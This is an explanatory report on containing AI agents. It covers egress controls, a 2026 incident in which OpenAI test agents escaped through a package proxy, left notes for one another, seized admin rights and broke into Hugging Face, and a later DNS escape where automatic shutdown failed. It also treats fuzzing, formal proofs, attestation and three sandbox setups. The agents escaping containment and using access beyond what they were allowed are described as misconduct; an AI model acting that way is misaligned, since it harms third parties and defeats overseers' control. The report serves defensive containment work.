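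Name lookup (DNS) translates a server's name into its network address. If the local lookup server doesn't have the address, it normally forwards the request to other servers on the internet. The request carries a little information out and the reply brings some back, so a sandbox with unrestricted name lookup isn't offline. A safer lookup server uses a fixed list of internal names and forwards nothing.

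An artifact store holds files that jobs produce or need, such as datasets, trained models and container images. Agents that can write to the same store can use it to exchange messages. If other machines run files from the store, an agent that replaces one of those files may get its own code to run on those machines. The operator can give each sandbox a separate area of the store and have other machines check each file's cryptographic fingerprint before using it.

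Cloud VMs often have a metadata service that can issue temporary credentials for the cloud account. Operators should block access to it from any sandbox that doesn't need it.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the agents looked elsewhere for answers.

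The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a proxy made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI had chosen this arrangement because many tasks need ordinary software, and a proxy seemed safer than letting every container contact public registries.

OpenAI had two months of warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, using a shared credential meant for installing packages. On 26 May some of them reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service with tighter rules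 and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet again.

There they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained root on at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access on one Kubernetes cluster and started a privileged container in another. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

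Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports the main points. The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on a worker, took cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The disclosure is good independent evidence because Hugging Face published it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to the longer report that Hugging Face published later that month.

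Some boundaries held:

| Boundary | What happened | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on direct internet access | Held | Added a second, independent layer of network controls |
| OpenAI's package proxy | Failed, and gave agents a route to the internet | Removed it from the environment |
| Container inside OpenAI's VM | Failed; two agents gained root in the VM | Required a microVM for every workload in that environment |
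| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Failed; agents ran code and took credentials | Fixed the flaws, replaced credentials and restricted what its clusters will run |
| Hugging Face's public models and published packages | No evidence of tampering with models; packages verified clean | Rebuilt compromised servers and improved its alerts |

The microVM requirement fixes a weakness, but it wouldn't have prevented the break-in by itself. One of the agents with root in its VM tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then got out through Artifactory. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described models moving through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. The technical report followed a longer investigation and identifies Artifactory as the main route, so it is the better source on what failed.

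The agents also controlled a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, and used it to relay traffic. Modal says its platform and the container's isolation were not compromised.

OpenAI's own research network suffered more damage on 19 July. In one run, agents used a recent, publicly known Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) to get from a container to root on the host. In another, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. They then became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster and obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. They used these credentials to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic, and may have opened part of the internal network to the internet.

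OpenAI says these events played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. They still show why a network boundary shouldn't depend on settings that can be changed with a cluster's credentials. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from altering their own boundaries. An assessor should ask which account can edit the firewall and whether anything in the cluster holds that account's credentials.

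OpenAI believes its current monitoring, in which other models read an agent's reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring with hindsight, and in June staff received an alert and let the run continue.

A simple configuration mistake can have similar results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing without escaping a sandbox, because someone had accidentally given them an internet connection. An operator can catch such mistakes before each evaluation by trying to reach an outside machine from inside the sandbox.

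### The September pause

By 18 August OpenAI had begun removing shared services and reducing permanent privileges so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The work delayed research considerably. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and many workloads for its next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to the new environment. Monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

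TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another research model escaped containment on 20 September by using a gap in the filtering of name lookups. It contacted an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

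OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models, and said it would resume them after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. Far less went wrong than in July, but the shutdown's failure is a serious concern because the shutdown was meant to limit the damage when another control failed.

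OpenAI then cut live internet access from all frontier training. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models now use a stored copy of the web. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI) reports that the models escaped hardened VMs, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It was much better to find these serious gaps in the new design through a test than through another incident, but a later test that finds none would still leave some doubt.

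OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes these tests as continual and outlines a way to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job should stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

Control Room, the system that stops jobs, covers all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads. A model runs on an inference server, which must process a request before each new step in a task. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the server first checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The server caches recent permissions, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse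 all requests that depend on it.

Refusing requests by default is a good design because a broken control then stops work instead of letting it continue unsupervised. But the 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives the order. In September the alert took up to 15 minutes, so detection would probably account for most of the delay even if the shutdown worked. Cutting off the model also doesn't necessarily end a program it has already started. An operator who copies this design should make the same order stop the sandbox and disconnect its network, and should regularly test the whole sequence, starting with the alert.

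### Choosing how much egress to allow

Operators can combine several restrictions, each of which makes some kind of work harder.

| Choice | What it protects against | Work it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| No egress | Misuse of any network service | Installing packages, looking things up, using live websites |
| Offline package copy | An agent reaching the internet through a package proxy | Using new or unusual packages |
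| Filter outside the VM | An agent changing the rules after taking over the guest | Open-ended browsing, and any task that needs a new destination |
| Short-lived credentials | Long use of a stolen credential | Jobs that run for days and must keep renewing access |
| Separate cluster | An escaped agent reaching other teams' systems | Sharing GPUs, data and administrators |

A sandbox with no egress suits tests of dangerous abilities and many self-contained programming tasks. The operator installs the necessary software beforehand, then sends commands and collects results through a channel that the host controls. The results come from an untrusted agent, so whatever reads them should not run them or follow instructions in them.

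When agents need to choose their own packages, an offline copy is the best replacement for a proxy. A read-only disk attached to each sandbox is safer than a shared server because agents can't leave notes on it. Somebody has to update the copy and check new packages, and urgent fixes will arrive later than from a public registry. The copy also has to contain what the tasks require. OpenAI found that its agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access didn't work, so operators should remove tasks that can't be completed offline.

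Some tasks, such as booking travel or testing a website, need the live internet. A filter outside the VM, like the host firewall in Vercel's sandbox, can limit which destinations the agent reaches. It should also limit what the agent can do at each one and apply the same rules to DNS lookups. For research tasks, an agent can read a stored copy of the web without a live connection, but the pages go out of date and the agent can't log in or submit forms.

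If credentials had been short-lived, many of the tokens that agents found online would already have expired. Short lifetimes help much less if an agent steals the key that signs the credentials. OpenAI's agents stole Artifactory's signing key and could then issue themselves new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. Signing keys therefore belong on a machine that neither the sandbox nor its permitted services can read from.

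A separate cluster costs the most, since some GPUs will sit idle while another team waits for GPUs. It is worth the money for cyber evaluations and for agents with root on a GPU server, provided the cluster is actually separate. Hugging Face ran several clusters, but agents obtained a credential for the tool that managed access to them and used it to list about 54 destinations. A high-risk cluster needs its own administrator accounts and its own copy of the packages, and it should have no private network link to the rest of the company.

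## How far testing, audit, attestation and new proofs can reach

Egress limits and separate clusters reduce the damage when a layer fails, but an assessor also wants to know how likely each layer is to fail. For most layers, the main public evidence is a list of past flaws. Operators and vendors can produce better evidence, but no method works equally well on every layer.

### Fuzzing programs and drivers

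A fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for failures. Purely random inputs rarely get far, because most programs reject malformed data almost immediately. Modern fuzzers therefore use coverage feedback. A special compiler adds code at each branch in the program to record which way it went, and the fuzzer then repeats a simple loop:

1. It takes an input from a collection, which starts with a few valid examples, and changes it slightly.
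2. It runs the program on the new input and records the branches taken.
3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it usually discards it.

Over hours or days, the collection fills with inputs that get past the early checks. Many memory errors don't crash a program, so testers also use sanitizers, tools that report memory accesses outside the right buffer.

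Ordinary fuzzers do poorly on GPU programs because they record branches only on the CPU. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes an NVIDIA fuzzer that also tracks branches on the GPU, even in closed libraries. In tests on 14 CUDA programs, it found 43 previously unknown bugs, 19 of them in NVIDIA's own libraries. Developers have fixed 40 of the 43. The sanitizers contributed most. An ordinary fuzzer found 11 of the bugs, cuFuzz with sanitizers but no GPU branch tracking found 30, and the default version with both found 36.

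These bugs mostly don't affect containment, because the libraries run inside the sandbox with the agent's own rights. But some of them let a malformed image make NVIDIA's decoding libraries write outside their buffers. A trusted machine that decodes an agent's images, perhaps to grade its work, therefore needs a library that can withstand hostile input.

To test the boundary itself, a fuzzer has to send requests to the kernel driver, which is harder because the effect of one request depends on many earlier ones. *Moneta*, a research fuzzer from 2025, records the driver's state while real programs use the GPU, then restores copies of that state elsewhere and fuzzes them in parallel. It found five unknown bugs in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's. The vendors confirmed all ten, and five received CVE numbers. Malmain's *Build a Fake Phone, Find Real Bugs* describes similar work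 on Qualcomm's phone driver, which runs in an emulator so that researchers can collect coverage on a large scale.

Driver fuzzing clearly works, but a campaign can miss many flaws. NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin alone disclosed more flaws than *Moneta* found in all three drivers. Google's syzbot system has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2017, yet Januscape and PwnEscape survived until 2026. A fuzzer also tests only the inputs its designers thought to vary. Most driver fuzzers imitate a hostile program, whereas *GPUBreach* reached the host through false data from the GPU. An assessor should ask whether the vendor also fuzzes messages from the GPU to the host.

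Another difficulty is recognising a wrong result that causes no crash, which testers call the oracle problem. GraphicsFuzz, an earlier tool, solved it for the compilers in graphics drivers that handle shaders, small programs that help draw an image. It made many versions of a shader, each changed in ways that shouldn't affect the image, and compared the results. A clear difference meant the compiler had made a mistake.

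Donaldson (2026), who led the project, reports that it found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver the team tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs, and another could freeze a machine running NVIDIA's Linux driver. Google bought the company behind the tool in 2018 and used the tool to extend the official tests for drivers that support Vulkan, a graphics standard. Some drivers that had already passed those tests turned out to have bugs, so a conformance certificate is weak evidence of security.

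Most security rules have no such convenient comparison. The three serious flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit broke rules about what a container may influence, and a sanitizer would not have reported them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways to find such flaws with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. That result is encouraging for the container tools, because a reader can often spot their flaws in the code.

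### NCC Group's review of AWS Nitro

Human auditors can also find logic flaws if the client asks them to examine the parts of the system where those flaws occur. In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the architecture of its Nitro System. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the review as focused on specific claims about the security of Nitro's APIs.

There were seven claims, listed by Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*:

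- AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying host.
- Administrative APIs cannot access customer content on the host.
- Employees have no way to access customer content on a server's own storage or on encrypted network disks.
- Employees have no way to access encrypted data sent over the network.
- Administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
- AWS always logs access to those APIs.
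- Hosts run only tested and signed software, which an authorised service deploys.

NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design", which is useful to a customer who worries about AWS's staff. But a sandbox needs assurance that a hostile VM can't escape, and none of the claims covers that. The last claim comes closest, since it should make it harder for an intruder to install altered software on a host.

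A design review also can't show that the code follows the design, and this one took place three years before AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) told a conference that the review had affirmed "all Nitro System security claims". An assessor should take "all" to mean the seven claims above.

Quarkslab's audit of NVIDIA's open kernel modules was more relevant to containment because it examined code that a hostile program can reach directly. When a vendor offers an audit report, the assessor should first check its scope to see which attacker the auditors considered and whether they examined the code or only the design.

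### SPARK in firmware and Rust in drivers

Some vendors try to prevent flaws by writing code in a language that rules many of them out. In 2018, NVIDIA began evaluating SPARK, a language based on Ada. By the end of 2022 it had trained more than 50 developers, according to a case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools. AdaCore also reports that NVIDIA has used SPARK to authenticate GPU firmware, start the chip and build parts of a small kernel that isolates programs.

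"Written in SPARK" can mean several things, because developers choose how much to prove:

| Level | What the tools prove |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The code never reads uninitialised data, and data flows only where the developer declared |
| Silver | The code also has no run-time errors, such as buffer overflows or division by zero |
| Gold | It also has particular properties that the developer wrote down |
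| Platinum | It does everything in a full specification of its behaviour |

NVIDIA's main goal has been to prove the absence of run-time errors, which is SPARK's Silver level. In code that checks a firmware signature, a Silver proof rules out a buffer overflow that would let an attacker take control. It doesn't rule out accepting an old, vulnerable version with a valid signature, because that isn't a run-time error. The Supermicro flaws that let altered firmware pass a signature check weren't run-time errors either. Outsiders can't see which level each NVIDIA component reached, because the source is closed. Nothing public suggests that NVIDIA has rewritten the GSP's large main firmware in SPARK.

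Rust gives weaker guarantees than formal proof but is easier to adopt. Linux developers, including some at NVIDIA, are writing a Rust driver called Nova for NVIDIA GPUs. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors in ordinary code, but a driver also has to write to hardware registers and share buffers with a device. Developers mark the code for such operations as "unsafe" and must check it themselves. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem.

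In December 2025, Linux's maintainers issued the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel, for a timing error involving an unsafe operation that could crash the machine. On the same day, they issued more than 150 CVEs for C code. The kernel has far more C than Rust, so these counts aren't a fair comparison of the two languages, but they do show that most of the flaws are still in C code.

Because Nova is written in Rust, it should remove many memory errors of the kind in NVIDIA's bulletins. Rust won't by itself make the driver check what the GPU sends it, because Rust's rules don't apply to a device that writes to memory by DMA. Nova also leaves most of the GPU's management to the closed GSP firmware. An assessor of a Rust driver should ask how much of it is unsafe code and who has reviewed those parts.

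### What an attestation report establishes

Operators who can't inspect firmware can at least find out which version is running. Attestation typically has three steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the device starts, each piece of software computes a cryptographic fingerprint, *m*, of the next piece before running it. The device combines this with the value in a protected register, *R*, by a one-way function *H*: R_new = H(R_old, m). Later software can't remove an earlier entry without changing the final value.
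2. **Signature.** The operator sends the device a random number. The device signs the register's value and the random number with a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. **Check.** The operator follows a chain of certificates from the signature to the manufacturer, confirms that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with a list of expected values.

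A valid attestation report identifies a genuine device and the firmware it started with, whether or not that firmware is flawed. An operator would catch an eight-GPU Hopper server with the flawed VBIOS (CVE-2024-0141) only if the list of expected values omitted that version.

Attestation can still help when a GPU passes from one sandbox to another. The operator can reset the card, use a machine the agent never controlled to request a new attestation report, and refuse to reuse the card if the measurements have changed. This would catch altered firmware, but not leftover data or a weakness in the original firmware.

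### Protecting a guest from its host

Vendors usually sell attestation as part of confidential computing. A customer sends secrets to an encrypted VM only after checking the VM's attestation report. Wilson's slides say confidential computing guards against insiders, cloud operators, other tenants and the customer's own administrators. A sandbox has the opposite purpose of protecting the host from the guest.

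Memory encryption doesn't stop a guest from sending hostile packets or exploiting a virtual device. It can make containment harder, because a monitor on the host can no longer read the agent's memory. Confidential computing helps if the operator puts something other than the agent in the protected VM, as Airlock does with the program that enforces its rules.

The technology has limits even for its intended purpose. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that an overlooked controller inside the GPU undermined some designs for protecting GPU data.

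In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers' main memory. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 between the CPU and its DDR5 memory and recovered secret keys from confidential VMs on current Intel and AMD servers, including those that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. With stolen attestation keys, the researchers could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, making a workload appear protected when it was not.

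The attacker needs physical access to the server as well as control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. That position is reasonable for an operator who owns the building, and a sandboxed agent can't attach anything to a motherboard. It is less reassuring for someone who relies on attestation because they don't trust the people running the data centre. They need evidence about who can open the server as well as a valid signature.

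### What AI-written proofs covered in 2026

Attestation would be much more useful if the software it identified had been proved correct. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for nearly everything on a server, since even seL4 took about 20 person-years. The following table shows how large a GPU driver is by comparison. Donaldson gives the figures for seL4 and the compiler CompCert, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives those for the project with Theorem, a verification company.

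| Software | Size | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | About 6,000 lines | About 32,000 lines |
| seL4, as first published | 8,700 lines of C | About 165,000 lines, from specification to C |
| A program in the Anthropic and Theorem project | 18,000 machine instructions | About 600,000 lines |
| AMD's Linux GPU driver | Nearly 6.4 million lines | None published |

seL4 needed about 19 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, AMD's driver would need roughly 120 million. This is only a crude estimate. Much of the driver consists of register descriptions that would need little proof, but Donaldson also cites a study suggesting that proofs grow with the square of the size of the statement they prove.

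The project that Anthropic and Theorem announced in October 2026 produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET. A few years ago, a driver that needed 120 million lines would have seemed out of reach, but length alone is no longer a good reason to think so. What the project proved is a better guide to the remaining obstacles.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes a fuzzer's input to the library. Software compiled each harness and its library into one RISC-V program and generated a theorem stating that the program never crashes. Claude wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq checked it. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version.

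*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 harnesses and every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion. The proofs cover every operating system response and memory layout that the formal model allows. Some harnesses also check that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and the proofs cover those checks too.

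The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes that a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is a stronger result and concerns code closer to a sandbox's boundary.

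The theorems have to express the right property, and the models of RISC-V and Linux have to match real machines. The models cover only single-threaded programs. Most servers use x86 or Arm processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a similar end-to-end proof for one x86 Linux program, so the restriction to RISC-V looks temporary.

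Choosing what to prove is harder. A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in a fixed order, and the proof covers only that use. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens an input, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof succeeds for every input up to 64 MB. But the library limits each read to the size of the whole input instead of the part that remains. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte input will read 16 bytes past the end, and the proof doesn't cover that program.

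They then measured how many of each library's functions the harnesses used. The average over 29 libraries was 22.1%. They also used language models to write broader harnesses that try any legal sequence of calls:

| Library | Functions in the original harness | Functions in the broader harness |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd (compression) | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap (network capture) | 9.4% | 88.7% |
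| cJSON (data files) | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

Fuzzing with the broader harnesses revealed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved the libraries correct against those harnesses, which will be harder because a proof must cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because people couldn't properly review a harness that large.

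The broader harnesses assume that the calling program follows the library's rules, but an agent attacking a GPU driver has no reason to follow the driver's rules. A useful theorem about the driver would therefore have to cover every sequence of requests, valid or not, from any number of programs at once.

Fuzzing also remains useful for verified software. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for proofs about small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed it and an unverified rival with about 64 million altered inputs to test whether the compiled code behaved as the proof assumed. The fuzzing exposed several bugs in the rival but never made Keel crash or hang.

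### The dispute over proving whole systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI would make proof practical for software and hardware throughout society. They reasoned that finding a proof may take enormous intelligence, but a small, simple program can check it, so people can rely on a proof from an AI system they don't trust. They also proposed hardware that provably follows its rules and detects tampering.

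David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a related plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. They expected AI to help build all three.

Andrew Dickson replied to this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also in 2024. Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols, not physical things, so it can't guarantee what a real machine will do. Someone has to show that the model matches the machine, and then keep inspecting the machine in case it changes. Dickson was mainly concerned with AI's effects on the physical world, which are far harder to model than a server, but the objections about specifications, hardware and physical conditions apply to servers too.

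Optimists have largely been right that AI would reduce the work of formal verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification mainstream because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again. Donaldson, who had moved from proof to fuzzing because proof was so hard to scale, now regards the models of late 2025 as a turning point. Microsoft's cryptographers have begun verifying their Rust code as they write it, and one of them says in the Lean slides that the team verifies code faster than it can write it.

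Nobody has extended this to a whole server. The programs in the Anthropic and Theorem project run alone, on one thread, with Linux represented by a model. A proof about a server would have to include Linux itself, running on many cores, and the server's devices. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets for AI-assisted proof, but calls even those resource-intensive. A GPU driver or the Linux kernel would exceed that limit, but Firecracker would probably fit within it, as would the code that sets up an IOMMU and much of NVIDIA's container toolkit.

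Proofs of smaller components would still be valuable. A good proof of the container toolkit might have prevented all three of its serious flaws. But a proof of Firecracker would not have stopped PwnEscape, because that flaw was in the host kernel's networking code.

Dickson's point about specifications has become stronger as proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is optimistic about the technology but observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many things, and that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

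Donaldson's Keystone project aims to verify the software that serves language models, partly to isolate users who share a GPU from one another. A British government agency funds it through a programme that Dalrymple created. The project has an unusually clear goal because a well-defined mathematical function determines a language model's correct output. The rule that an agent must learn nothing about another user's data is harder to specify, because the specification has to define which signals, such as timing, count as leaks.

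Closed hardware is a serious obstacle but perhaps not a permanent one. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs are about machine code, so in principle a similar method could work on firmware that NVIDIA releases only as a binary. The GSP even has a RISC-V core. But its firmware runs without Linux and controls hardware that outsiders can't describe accurately. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor in the H100 handles attestation. NVIDIA has the documents that a proof would need, so the quickest route is probably for customers to demand that NVIDIA produce the proofs and publish enough of the specification for others to judge it. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable hardware would be better, but it wouldn't help with the GPUs already in data centres.

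Dickson's case is hardest to answer when it concerns physical assumptions. A proof of the driver would not have prevented *GPUBreach* from flipping bits in the GPU's page tables. Supporters of proofs can reply that a model may include such faults, as the mathematics of error-correcting memory does. But *GPUThor* produced three flips in one block, which left that mathematics correct but violated the assumption that three would almost never occur. Only tests on real cards could have revealed that the assumption was wrong.

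## Assessing three containment setups

Whether a layer is good enough depends on who is trying to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or deliberately planted weaknesses. Conditions favoured the models, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

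Escaping a VM takes different skills from moving through a company network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests on real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones. That leaves some margin, but probably not for long. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, so every assessment needs a date and the name of the model it considered.

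OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The three assessments below assume an agent at that level. It has root in its guest, has details of every published flaw, can work for days, and may cooperate with copies of itself in other sandboxes. It has no physical access to the hardware and no help from the operator's staff. A setup passes if this agent can't control the host, reach another sandbox, or send data anywhere the operator hasn't approved.

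### Setup A: agent code above a verified isolation component

The operator rents VMs on AWS's Graviton5 servers and gives each agent its own VM. The VMs have no GPUs, and the model runs elsewhere.

| Layer trusted | Best evidence | Worst published failure | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Engine: starting, running and stopping VMs | Proof | None known | Nothing; AWS maintains it |
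| Isolation Engine: devices and interrupts | Rust and testing; proof unfinished | None known in Nitro; ITScape broke similar code in KVM | Attach fewer devices |
| Nitro Cards | Proofs about parts of the firmware | None known | Attach fewer disks and network interfaces |
| Processor | AWS's testing; separate cores for most VMs | Spectre-type leaks on Arm designs | Avoid VM types that share cores |
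| Cloud account and management software | NCC Group's design review | OpenAI's agents obtained cloud credentials | Use a separate account; block the metadata service |
| Permitted network services | The operator's own tests | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package proxy | Allow fewer services; use offline copies |

"None known" is weak evidence because AWS made the engine generally available only in June 2026. The proof is much better evidence, but it doesn't cover the second row, which matters even without a GPU. Saidi says the engine controls all access to a VM's memory, processor registers and input and output devices. A CPU-only VM still has a network card and usually a disk. On AWS these are PCI devices, and AWS has tested but not yet proved the part of the engine that manages them.

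Interrupt handling is also unproved. VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* describes ITScape as most serious for Arm hosts that run untrusted VMs, as these Graviton5 servers do. Nothing suggests that Nitro has the same flaw, but ITScape shows that interrupt handling is a bad part of a hypervisor to leave unproved. Saidi writes that AWS will extend verification to all the engine's major security components.

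Setup A has the strongest public evidence that it resists escape. An agent in it would do better to look for a credential or a misconfigured service, so the operator should put most of the remaining effort into securing credentials and checking service configurations.

### Setup B: microVMs on ordinary Linux

Vercel's sandbox is a well-documented example. The operator runs Firecracker on its own or rented physical servers, with a firewall on each host.

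| Layer trusted | Best evidence | Worst published failure | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM | Long use, fuzzing and Google's rewards | Januscape gave a guest root on the host | Turn off nested virtualisation; patch quickly |
| Firecracker | Rust, few devices and a public contest | The contest winner got past it through the host kernel | Keep it updated |
| Host kernel's network code | Long use and fuzzing | PwnEscape | Remove the network card where possible |
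| Host firewall | The same contest | A filtering flaw that could let data out | Run it on separate hardware |
| Processor | Vendor testing | VMScape leaked a disk-encryption key | Update the kernel; keep secrets off the host |
| Board firmware | Signature checks | Attackers exploited AMI's login bypass | Update it; isolate the management controller |
| Permitted network services | The operator's own tests | As in setup A | As in setup A |

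Vercel names the microVM as its security boundary for running code. That is right as a design rule, but it makes the list of trusted software look shorter than it is. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) points out that the host's network code is also part of the isolation boundary.

Fikar's *Zapscape* places that flaw in KVM's older software method for tracking guest memory, where it had been since 2020. Januscape and another 2026 KVM flaw were in the same code, so turning off nested virtualisation probably puts all three out of a guest's reach.

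The firewall has a worse recent record than its contest result suggests. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel's network filtering that could let agents send data outside approved networks. AIR published the finding in October, six weeks after the contest closed.

Setup B is reasonable for everyday coding agents if the operator patches within days and keeps nothing valuable on the hosts. It isn't enough by itself for evaluating a model's hacking ability. For that, the operator should add dedicated machines, block every route out, and enforce the block somewhere other than the host.

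### Setup C: a GPU server that runs the model and its tools

In this setup, one server holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that serves the model, and the containers where the model runs commands. The setup is simple to build but the hardest of the three to defend.

| Layer trusted | Best evidence | Worst published failure | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
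| Serving software and NVIDIA's libraries | Fuzzing | A malformed image could make decoding libraries write outside their buffers | Accept only text |
| Host kernel, shared with the tool containers | Long use and fuzzing | Container escape through Unix-domain sockets | Move the tools to a VM or another server |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Fixes for known flaws | A container image could take over the host | Build every image; update the toolkit separately |
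| GPU driver | Fuzzing; an audit of the open part | The NHN Cloud breach | Patch it; give tool containers no GPU |
| GPU firmware | Signature checks; SPARK in some parts | Code execution in the DGX Spark's root firmware | Update every firmware package, including the VBIOS |
| GPU memory | Laboratory tests on a few cards | Root on the host despite ECC and an IOMMU | Prefer cards with HBM; keep ECC on |
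| IOMMU, processor and board firmware | Vendor testing and signature checks | AMI's login bypass | Check IOMMU groups; update firmware |
| Cluster software and permitted services | The operator's own tests | OpenAI's agents became cluster administrators | Use a separate cluster and accounts |

If the tool containers have no access to the GPU's device files, the agent's code can't send requests straight to the driver. This restriction is worthwhile, but the containers still share a kernel with the driver and the serving software, so one kernel flaw would give the agent control of the kernel, the driver and the serving software.

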